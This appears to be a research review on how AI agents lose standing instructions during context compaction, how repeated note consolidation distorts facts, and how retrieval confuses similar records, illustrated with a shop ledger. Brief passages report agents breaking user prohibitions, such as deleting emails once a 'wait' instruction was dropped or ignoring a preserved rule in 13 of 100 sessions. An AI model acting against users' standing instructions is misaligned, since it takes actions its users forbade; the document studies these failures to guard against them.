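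To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They put one at a time into the first user message of long histories from tool-using agents, research agents and ordinary chats. A judge model then checked whether the summary still contained the instruction. These are the percentages of summaries written by a language model that kept it.

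| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic's | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. Survival rates were much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at best for those of 10,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew with the history. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens about a tool-use history of 10,000 tokens and 857 about one of 100,000, so each instruction shared nearly the same space with ten times as much material.

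The paper's headline result is that summaries keep 17% of standing instructions on average. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, so it was very unlikely to preserve an instruction from the first message. The other deletes words that a small classifier labels unimportant. Both kept almost none of the instructions, and without them the average is 23%.

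### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found much better results in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They took 44 sessions that included compaction, had a model list the 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction, and checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved 81%.

The summaries lost some types of constraint far more often than others. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of prohibitions and scope limits, such as "don't touch this file". Wang and colleagues found that process instructions survived least often.

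In the shop, a summary would probably keep the feature requirement "make a monthly sales report with a column for returns", but it might drop the prohibition "don't pay any supplier until I confirm". Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the prohibition, and nothing in the remaining work will indicate that the rule existed.

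They also tracked three rules in ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing one. The rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from or wrapped around the original. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The rise is also partly due to which models were still in the sample. The GPT models dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 from the start, and they probably wrote most of the late summaries because they compacted far more often.

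### Why the two studies differ

Differences between the models alone could explain the gap between 17% and 81%. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the models behind the 17% were small or medium-sized open ones. In Wang and colleagues' table, the open models average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini 50%. In the ProgramBench test, which used the same summary prompt for every model, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per summary, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.3-Codex 9%.

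The prompt also affects what a summary keeps, though the effect is hard to predict. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised constraint survival from 26% to 98% in the research histories but lowered it from 28% to 7% in the chats. The ProgramBench prompt also had an instruction to include constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries.

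The data also differ. Wang and colleagues added their instructions to unrelated histories. They also built each chat history from about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could easily treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The programmers in SWE-chat stated constraints on their current work and could do so at any point. Position had a large effect in Wang and colleagues' tests. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, an instruction in a tool-use history survived 36% of the time at the beginning, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end.

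Results can be poor even on realistic data. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of them. These tests didn't include GPT-5.4-mini or any larger commercial model, which again suggests that the summarizer is a major cause of the losses.

Finally, the studies count different things. More than a third of the constraints in SWE-chat are feature requirements, while Wang and colleagues study only instructions about how to carry out a task. The closest comparison in SWE-chat is its process instructions, 64% of which survived. Wang and colleagues also told their judge model to be strict, while Salle and colleagues' judge accepted anything that the summary clearly implied. With a second judge model, overall survival in SWE-chat was about 75%. For an owner whose agent runs on a strong commercial model, a loss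 of roughly one process instruction in three at a compaction is a more useful estimate than either study's headline figure.

### What the agent can recover from disk

Task scores can stay level while rules disappear because the agent can look up what it needs for the task. Salle and colleagues point out that most benchmarks have a fixed goal and no user who changes the instructions, and that the agent works in files that compaction doesn't touch. After each summary, the agent can reread its own code to see what it has built. But a rule that appeared once in the conversation isn't saved in those files. They conclude that current benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" and make compaction look safer than it is for an agent that takes instructions from a person.

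By this argument, if the agent books every delivery as soon as it arrives, compaction can remove the conversation about the mugs without affecting the ledger's entry of 12 units at $4.80. Compaction endangers only information not yet saved to disk, such as a delivery that the owner has mentioned but the agent hasn't entered, and the owner's standing instructions.

The agent also has to reread the ledger instead of working from the summary. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. A month's sales total also depends on nearly every line.

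The SWE-chat figures support only part of the argument. They measure whether the summary mentions a constraint, and feature requirements scored well on that measure without any help from files. This fits the idea that models write down what they need to continue, but it doesn't show that the agents recovered anything from disk.

It is also unclear how often dropping a rule from the summary leads an agent to break it. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. For constraints that came up again in SWE-chat, the figures were 29% and 19%. Either difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke rules before its first compaction, when the full instructions were still in its context. The gap was wider in the inbox experiment, probably because deleting emails was the obvious next step once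 the instruction to wait was gone. Paying an invoice due tomorrow would be a similarly obvious step.

### Pinning standing instructions

A harness can prevent the loss by storing standing instructions outside the conversation and inserting them again after every compaction, which is called pinning. The simplest way is to put them in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model. In OpenCode, for instance, the system prompt stays in place when a summary replaces the conversation. Twenty rules of 20 tokens each would take up 400 tokens, which is very little even in a small window.

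The owner will also state new rules in conversation, and the system has to recognize them. Wang and colleagues used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. It checks each user message for lasting instructions and adds any new ones to a list. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary. The list contained 94% of the instructions from the tool-use histories, 95% from the research histories and 90% from the chats. Extending the ordinary summary prompt with a request to preserve standing instructions helped much less. In the chats, it raised the share of instructions that survived from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3.

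Moving an instruction to the end of the context also makes a model more likely to follow it. In a test with six of the instructions, gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools. It complied 32% of the time with the summary alone and nearly always when the instruction came right after the summary. With the full history and no compaction, it complied only 73% of the time, because the instruction was about 100,000 tokens back. A summary with a pinned list of standing instructions can therefore work better than a context window large enough to avoid compaction.

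The extractor was least reliable with rules about actions, such as not sending messages without approval, and missed about 12% of them. It also rewrites each rule as a single sentence in its own words, which could turn "until I confirm" into something looser, so the list should also include the shop owner's exact words. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds rules. If the owner later writes "You can pay 0417 without asking," the old rule stays on the list with the new one, and the model has to work out which applies. A short list that the owner can read and edit would make both problems easier to catch.

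The model may disregard even a perfectly preserved rule, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions with a reminder. For payments, the owner can have the payment tool refuse any transfer that lacks a confirmation.

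## Distilling notes again and again

Consolidation rewrites the notes an agent keeps for later, whereas compaction shortens the conversation it is working in. For example, the shop's agent might reread its supplier notes and the week's deliveries every Sunday night, then replace the old notes with a new set of general ones. By May, the entries for the mugs might have become "0417 sells mugs at around $5 and tends to raise prices in spring". Designers want this because raw notes pile up and a general lesson can help with a supplier the agent has never dealt with. But the agent reads the new notes in every later session and starts the next Sunday's rewrite from them.

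### A hundred rounds of telephone

The simplest version of this is the children's game of telephone, in which each player passes on what the last one said. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the game with small open models and 450 texts of 100 to 200 words, taken from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In each of 100 rounds, a model translated the text from English into another language and back, and the next round started from the result.

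One chain, which went through Thai, began with a lorry driver whose load had written off a passing car worth £50,000. By round 10 a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by round 100 a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The digits stayed the same throughout, but the currency and what the amount was for had changed. Code that only checks whether each number also occurs in the source would not have flagged any error.

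A judge model measured the losses by splitting each text into single claims and checking them against the original. In chains that mixed two models and four foreign languages, only about 5% of the claims were still correct by round 10. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly than chains through Thai. Rephrasing in English, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning, also lost facts, and the loss hadn't leveled off after 100 rounds. Stricter prompts and reducing the models' randomness almost to zero both helped. In a test with French, the reduced randomness limited the loss to a slight drop in the first two rounds.

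Repeated rewriting can also pull different texts toward the same result. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, called such an end point an attractor. They gave six models 20 texts each and had them rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text over 50 generations, with five chains per combination. They then fitted a straight line to the texts' properties before and after:

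final value = I + s × initial value

attractor position = I / (1 − s)

attractor strength = 1 − s

Suppose a note of 1,000 words ends at 550 words, and one of 100 words ends at 325. Then s is 0.25 and I is 300, so the attractor is 400 words and its strength is 0.75. If the chains continued, both notes would move closer to 400 words. At a strength of 0 there would be no pull toward the attractor, and at 1 every note would end at the same length.

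Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination they tested. Attractors were weakest when the model rephrased a text and strongest when it continued one, the task that gave it the most freedom. An instruction such as "Write down what you learned this week" is closer to taking inspiration from a text than to rephrasing it, so consolidating notes probably has a stronger attractor than plain copying does. However, the study measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, not whether details such as prices were preserved.

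### Newer models

The models in these two studies are old, but newer ones also lose details. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and the $4.7 million budget usually did. Dates survived 35% of the time and the 6–3 vote 30%. Percentages, quotes and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, yet people who read relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals.

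Hedges matter in business notes too. "0417 may raise prices in June" is a reason to ask, but if a rewrite changes "may" to "will", it becomes a reason to order early. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained hedges. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The larger Claude Opus 4.7, tested on a single paraphrase, made 17% of them more certain. In a test on scientific findings, 51% of paraphrases changed the certainty in either direction, and adding instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and invent nothing lowered this only to 40%.

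Whether such losses matter depends on how the notes are used. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times. Programs trained on the rephrased notes still predicted hospital readmission about as well as before, but were worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against inevitable drift. Zeng wrote messages that each contained 12 invented facts, such as a deadline, a budget and the name of a ticket's owner, and had a model restate each message six times, with instructions to reissue everything each time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of five formats, including prose, JSON and simple lists. The best results came from prose with an instruction to keep every name, number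 and code verbatim, which preserved all 1,200 facts. Adding an analysis task at every step barely changed the results. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts.

Much of the gap between this result and Ghafouri and Ferrara's probably comes from the instructions. They asked the model to share "the important parts", and it dropped the rest. The length of the chain can't explain the whole gap, since percentages and quotes had half-lives of one to three steps. Zeng's result shows that a capable model can restate values accurately when that is its only task, though a perfect score on 1,200 facts can't rule out an error rate of about 0.25%, or 45 wrong values in 18,000. The result doesn't show that consolidation is safe for a ledger, because consolidation, like Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt, requires a model to choose what to keep.

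Zeng also planted a wrong name in messages relayed by the small model. After three restatements, the name was still present in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The error didn't noticeably damage the other 11 facts.

### Lessons from solved puzzles

Many agents consolidate in order to learn, turning records of past tasks into lessons and revising those lessons as they do more tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the lessons stay useful. The main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that connects the two colored grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid.

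One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved with 100% accuracy without memory. A model wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, either consolidating the whole set at once (one-pass) or updating the lessons after each puzzle, as a working agent would (streaming). With one-pass lessons, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. With streamed lessons, its accuracy had fallen to about 54% by round 10. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the accuracy.) Both conditions used the same correct solutions, so bad source material can't explain the fall.

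Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on a broader set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. Over ten attempts, the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once without memory, but only 22 after one pass and 20 after ten. The drop from 33 to 22 is hard to interpret because the 33 puzzles seem to be the ones that the model had solved at least once in ten tries, so a fresh set of tries without memory might also have missed a few. This selection doesn't explain the fall in average accuracy from 55.1% to 38.5%, which is large compared with the variation of about five points between runs.

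They also let stronger models manage their own memory. Each ran in OpenCode at its highest reasoning setting and could inspect, revise or delete anything it had stored.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, and the other three models finished at or below theirs. The paper incorrectly states that all four finished at or below. The declines from the peak are also somewhat inflated, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The scores are all even numbers, which fits a test of 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's gain of two points would be a single puzzle. The results are still discouraging for anyone who expects notes to improve with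 every revision.

### Keeping the episodes instead

If consolidation discards useful information, an agent should do better with the original records. In another ARC-AGI test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what the update step could do.

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
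| Only adds lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Raw records gave the highest accuracy. Forbidding rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20, so the figures don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Apparently, a model shown a bad lesson while writing the next one tends to repeat the mistake. With both changes, accuracy was still 6.6 points lower than with raw records, so turning a record into a lesson for the first time also lowers accuracy.

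The pattern was similar on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with the full set of task logs, and 58% to 85% with lessons from several published systems. The results table labels the logs "summarized", so they may not have been completely raw. Lessons did work better than logs in a few cases elsewhere. When an agent could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records, it kept most of them and usually did better than an agent that had to consolidate every time.

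Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping everything has a limit. Raw histories grow without end, and an agent can't fit a year of them in its context window. Their results support keeping the records and consolidating less often, but they don't show that an agent can do without general notes forever.

### Three ways a lesson goes bad

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three mechanisms. The first is misgrouping, in which a model combines experiences that don't belong together. In their tests, which used six types of puzzle, an agent that had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step often merged different types into one lesson. An agent free to manage its own records eventually kept examples of all six types, though this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. At the shop, a weekly rewrite might combine suppliers 0417 and 0471 into "our mug supplier" and mix up their terms.

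A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. "Pay supplier 0417 after 30 days on orders over $500" becomes "pay suppliers after 30 days", which the agent then wrongly applies to every other account. In a series of 15 simulated science tasks, a memory consolidated across all tasks accumulated overgeneralized entries about five times as fast as memories built separately for each task. In an online shopping test, one bad lesson led the agent to click through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that lesson raised the agent's success rate.

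The third mechanism is overfitting, where a lesson describes the examples too closely. After repeatedly consolidating its notes on one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve those puzzles but failed on simple variations. For example, if supplier 0417 delivers mugs in boxes of 12 all spring, an agent might note that the supplier's boxes contain 12 units, and then trust that note over the delivery slip when a box of 10 arrives.

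### A playbook cut to 122 tokens

Consolidation can also fail in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering*, by a different group (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that rewrote its whole file of lessons at every step while learning to use simulated apps. At step 60, the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the file in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no lessons at all. At 50 tokens per entry, a cut to 122 tokens would reduce a week of the shop's ledger to two entries. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen, but nothing in the process prevented one.

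The paper's remedy, called ACE, stores lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. One model works on a task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns them into a short list of new items. Ordinary code then adds these to the file and updates the counters. Because no model ever rewrites the file, a bad update can add a wrong item but can't shrink the file from 18,000 tokens to 122.

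ACE removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, which would be dangerous for a ledger because it could discard a genuine second delivery. Its lessons also aren't always good. In the ALFWorld comparison by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini completed 90% of tasks with the task logs, but only 79% with ACE when ACE had no correct solutions to learn from. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the simulated apps, however, ACE scored 74%, higher than every version of the logs.

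### Useful lessons, missing facts

The puzzle results show that repeated consolidation can spoil correct material, but none of these accuracy figures measures how often it corrupts exact records such as amounts or dates. A fall from 100% to 54% on puzzles doesn't mean that 46% of the stored values were wrong. A lesson with every number right could still mislead the agent, and a lesson such as "check the delivery slip before booking stock" could be excellent without containing any values.

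*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how far apart the two goals are. It tested several memory systems with the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ACE tied for the best score on household tasks, at 97.8%. On LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations, it got none of the answerable questions right, and 100% of those where the correct response was that the conversation didn't contain the answer. The agent had learned from its notes how to do chores, but the notes didn't keep what anybody had said. This isn't a design defect, since ACE was built to collect strategies, but an owner couldn't tell from the agent's growing skill that its notes had lost the March price of the mugs.

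*Use and Disuse* also makes the best case for consolidation. Its system, Hippocam, divides work into nested goals. When the agent finishes a goal, a model replaces the messages about it with a short summary of the results. The model later condenses older summaries again, so unused material becomes steadily vaguer. Hippocam keeps the original messages in a tree beneath the summaries. The agent normally reads the summaries, but it can open any summary to see the messages behind it, and continue down the tree to the original text.

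This arrangement helped in several tests. In a task that required choosing among 50 software tools, accuracy was 78.7% with repeated consolidation and 65.7% when the system deleted old material instead. On household tasks, the success rate was nearly perfect with or without consolidation, but with it the agent needed 9.6 actions instead of 11.7 and started each task with less than half as much text. The first test compared consolidation with deleting old material, so it doesn't contradict the finding that raw records are more useful than lessons when they fit in the context.

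For exact records, the test with changing facts is more relevant. Its questions required combining several facts, some of which had since been revised. With 64,000 tokens of history, Hippocam answered 41% correctly when it could open the originals and 27% when it couldn't. Accuracy had been 97% with 6,000 tokens and 77% with 32,000. At the shop, 64,000 tokens would be less than a month of entries. Most of the owner's questions would be simpler than these, but a tree of summaries evidently can't replace a ledger that software can search by supplier and date.

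### Measuring drift by embedding distance

An owner who does let an agent consolidate its notes needs a way to notice when they have drifted. Lam, Li and colleagues propose a framework called SSGM for this in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). Their example is a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", another to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending wings made with one of the hottest peppers in the world. SSGM checks each new entry for contradictions with a set of protected facts. It also keeps an append-only log of what the agent observed and periodically uses it to correct the working notes.

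Lam and colleagues define drift as

δ = 1 − sim( E(M), E(K) )

where M is the current memory, K is the true content (in practice, the log), E turns each into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They then argue that regular corrections keep drift within bounds. If each rewrite adds at most 0.01 and the system corrects the notes every seven rewrites, drift stays near 0.07 however long the agent runs, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. Without corrections, the limit keeps growing with the number of rewrites.

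The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that no single rewrite does much damage and that the correction step works. An owner would most like to know whether those assumptions are true, and the collapse to 122 tokens contradicts the first. The paper describes a design and lists hypotheses for others to test, but it contains no experiments.

The measure is poorly suited to exact records, because entries that differ only in a digit have nearly the same embedding. If the software computes one embedding for the whole memory, a wrong digit in one of 18,000 entries will hardly change it. Much larger losses can also look small. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, about two thirds of the tracked details were gone, but similarity to the original was still about 0.78, a drift of only 0.22.

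Harmless changes can score as more drift than serious errors. For the security alerts in Khan and Lipizzi's test, Lam and colleagues' formula gives a drift of as little as 0.06 for confusing two incidents, and a median of 0.42 for correctly rewording an alert. A threshold low enough to catch the confused incidents would constantly flag correct rewordings. Embedding distance may still be useful for preferences and general lessons, where errors like a shift from "mild" to "very spicy" matter.

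The append-only log is the more valuable part of the proposal. With it, the shop's agent could write each Sunday's notes from the original entries, as in the one-pass condition of the puzzle experiment, so mistakes in last week's notes wouldn't carry over. A year of entries may be too much to read at once, but the agent could take one supplier at a time. It could then record that supplier 0417 tends to raise prices in spring, cite the supporting delivery notes by number, and leave the prices in the ledger.

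## Finding a record and stating it correctly

Suppose every earlier step went well. In June the shop's ledger still has a correct entry for 3 March showing 12 blue mugs from supplier 0417 at $4.80 each, with delivery note 2231. The owner asks the agent for the invoice total for that delivery. The right answer is $57.60, but the agent can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What the search returns | What the agent answers |
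|---|---|---|
| It doesn't find the right record | Ten later deliveries from supplier 0417 | "I have no record of delivery note 2231" |
| It uses a similar record | 12 blue mugs from supplier 0471 at $4.90 | $58.80 |
| It answers without a record | Nothing | $55.20, from a made-up price of $4.60 |

An owner who is told there is no record will probably look for the paper invoice. The $58.80 is more dangerous because a real ledger line supports it, and an owner who checks in a hurry will find 12 blue mugs and a price. Anyone who asks for the source of the $55.20 will catch the error, since no ledger line supports it.

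### Search by similarity

Most memory stores search by embedding. The software treats each embedding as an arrow in space (a vector) and scores every entry by the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the question's:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of arrow a. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The software passes the highest-scoring entries to the model.

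This lets a question about crockery find an entry about mugs, but it can also make similar facts hard to tell apart. Zahn and Chana give the example of erlotinib, a cancer drug that inhibits the protein EGFR at a concentration of 2.3 nM and the protein HER2 at 45.1 nM, so it is about 20 times weaker against HER2. Sentences stating these two facts share the drug, the wording and the type of measurement. Because an embedding mostly captures what a text is about, their arrows almost coincide. A question about EGFR then scores almost equally well against either sentence, and small differences in wording can decide which comes first.

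Zahn and Chana measured the problem with 40 documents in ten groups of four. They illustrate a group with trial reports on the same drug and protein that differ only in year, trial phase and result. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.977, an angle of about 12 degrees. The search ranked the right document first for 20% of queries, compared with 25% expected from picking one of the four at random.

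This was a small test with one small embedding model. The same model did very well on Zahn and Chana's main collection of invented drug facts, where each fact had a distinctive combination of compound, target and test. Given the top five results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly, even with 10,000 facts in the store. In the small test, five results could also have included all four documents in a confusable group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never mixed up 1,000 facts about near-identical gene mutations when Zahn and Chana put them directly into its context. The 20% therefore measures how well the embedding model ranked the documents, and answers based on the top five results might have been much more accurate.

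A shop has larger groups of similar records, though. If supplier 0417 delivers 12 blue mugs every week, the ledger gains 52 nearly identical lines in a year. A search that returns ten results and can't tell the lines apart has only a 19% chance of including the one for delivery note 2231.

Similarity search returns the nearest entries even when none is relevant. In one test from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, the system gets a question about a person it has no information about, and the search returns an essay about somebody else. The system passes if it says it has no information or asks for clarification, and fails if it applies the essay's details to the wrong person. An agent would make the same mistake if the owner asked for supplier 0471's payment terms and it gave supplier 0417's.

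One safeguard is to withhold doubtful results from the model. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) tested a controller that decides whether to insert a retrieved memory into a coding agent's prompt. The controller inserted no wrong memories when it could decline, but its rate of wrong insertions was 17.5% when it had to commit in every ambiguous case. Never inserting anything would also prevent wrong insertions, but the controller's total score under the paper's system of rewards and penalties was much better when it could decline. The paper argues that a wrong memory does more harm than a wrong answer because people can see and correct an answer, while a memory in the prompt affects every later step unnoticed.

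### Looking up an exact key

Zahn and Chana's remedy is to find records by a key. They store each fact as a subject, a predicate and a value, together with its source. A question then goes through four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku, extracts the subject and predicate from the question.
2. Code puts both into a standard form and computes a hash from them, which is a fixed-length fingerprint.
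3. A database returns the fact stored under that hash or reports that it has none.
4. A larger model, Claude Sonnet, writes the answer from the fact.

Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a lookup for supplier 0417 can't return supplier 0471's entry because the two look alike. In the tests with single facts, hash lookup gave the correct answer to every question with 10 to 10,000 facts in the store.

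The risk is now that the model reading the question extracts the wrong key. Claude Haiku extracted the right key from clean questions, chat messages and dense medical abstracts, but failed on 20% of oddly phrased questions. For example, "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" may not match a key that says "Ki for EGFR inhibition". The database then finds no match, so the user gets a false refusal instead of a wrong number. But if the model misreads 0417 as 0471, the database returns the other supplier's record with no sign of a mistake.

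The key also has to be unique. In Zahn and Chana's main collection, each pair of subject and predicate had exactly one value. That isn't true in their trial reports example, where every report gives a value for erlotinib against EGFR, so a usable key would also have to include the year or trial phase. At the shop, "supplier 0417, delivery note 2231" fits only one delivery, while "supplier 0417, price of blue mugs" fits every mug delivery of the year.

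Some stores hold both ledger lines and ordinary prose. For these, Zahn and Chana propose switching between the two methods according to how crowded the search results are:

ρ = average of cos(a, b) over all pairs of results

ρ measures how similar the search results are to one another. If three results have similarities of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 with one another, ρ is 0.97. When ρ is above 0.85, the software adds 0.5 to a document's score for each key it shares with the question. The scores of near-identical documents differ by much less than 0.5, so one shared key decides their order. Average ρ was 0.90 for queries on the 40 confusable documents and 0.47 for queries on SciFact, a standard collection of scientific texts. Using keys only above the threshold put the right document first for every query on the confusable set and didn't change the results on SciFact. Using keys for every search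 lowered ranking quality on SciFact by 4%.

These two collections differ greatly, so the test doesn't show where the threshold should be for a store in between. The published method also only reorders documents that the similarity search has returned, so if delivery note 2231 isn't among them, matching keys can't retrieve it. A ledger is crowded everywhere, so the shop has little use for the switch and should look up invoices by key from the start.

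### Reading the whole ledger

An agent doesn't need to search if all of its records fit in the context window. Zahn and Chana tested this by putting up to 7,000 facts in Claude Sonnet 4.5's context, enough to fill 97.5% of its 200,000 tokens. They asked for exact values, such as the binding affinity of one numbered compound for one numbered target. They report 100% accuracy for the full range, although one of five repetitions scored 97% at two of the sizes. With 30 questions per size, that suggests about two wrong answers in 750 for the collections of 1,000 facts or more.

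Zahn and Chana found no sign of the weakness that Du describes in the middle of long contexts. They suggest that structured facts with unique identifiers are easier to locate than passages of prose, which would help an agent that keeps a ledger. GPT-4o did far worse, scoring 93% in one repetition at 1,000 facts and 0% in the other four. This erratic result looks more like a technical fault or a refusal than poor memory, and Zahn and Chana consider both explanations.

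Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered everything correctly at 7,200 facts, with no gradual decline as its window filled up. At 7,400, the request failed because it was too long. The shop would hit that limit at about 4,000 entries of 50 tokens each, or after 80 days. Newer windows are much larger. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by an independent testing firm, lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's model of November 2026, enough for the shop's 900,000-token year. At the listed price of $8 per million tokens, reading the full ledger would cost $7.20 per question, or about 14 cents with the listed discount for text the provider has recently processed. Zahn and Chana put the cost of a key lookup at $0.002, whatever the size of the store.

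Recall from very long contexts has also improved. The table gives results from two tests. In MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce its reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of links between points and, in the version shown here, must identify which points can be reached from a starting point in a set number of steps.

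| Test | Model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The MRCR figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. The shorter contexts had 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the longer ones had up to a million. MRCR is closer to the shop's problem than a search for one odd sentence in a long text, because the model has to pick out one item among several similar ones. But it scores how much of the reply matches the correct answer, so one wrong digit in a long reply would hardly lower the score.

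The website Agentpedia took the GraphWalks figures from a system card (a detailed report on a new model) that Anthropic published in June 2026. The scores, for contexts of 256,000 and one million tokens, are F1 values, which fall when the model misses correct points or lists wrong ones. On an easier version that asks only which points link directly to a given one, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens. So it can find links almost perfectly at that length, but it makes more mistakes when it has to follow several in a row.

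Zahn and Chana found a similar gap in a much shorter context. They wrote 19 questions that each required two facts, such as first identifying the drug that inhibits two given proteins and then finding one of its values. With all 500 facts in the context, the model answered six correctly (32%), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on single facts in a collection of that size. With key lookups for each step, it answered 15 correctly (79%), and all four errors came from failing to break the question into the right steps. Nineteen questions are too few for precise percentages, but the difference is large. At the shop, "How much was the invoice for the delivery with the chipped mugs?" is a question of this type, because the agent has to find the delivery note number before it can find the invoice.

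### Facts that nobody asks for

Owners often need a fact without asking for it. Suppose supplier 0417 owes the shop $1.80 because it overcharged for the April mugs, and in June the owner tells the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent should deduct the $1.80. The instruction doesn't mention April, mugs or a credit, so a similarity search may not return the entry that records the debt.

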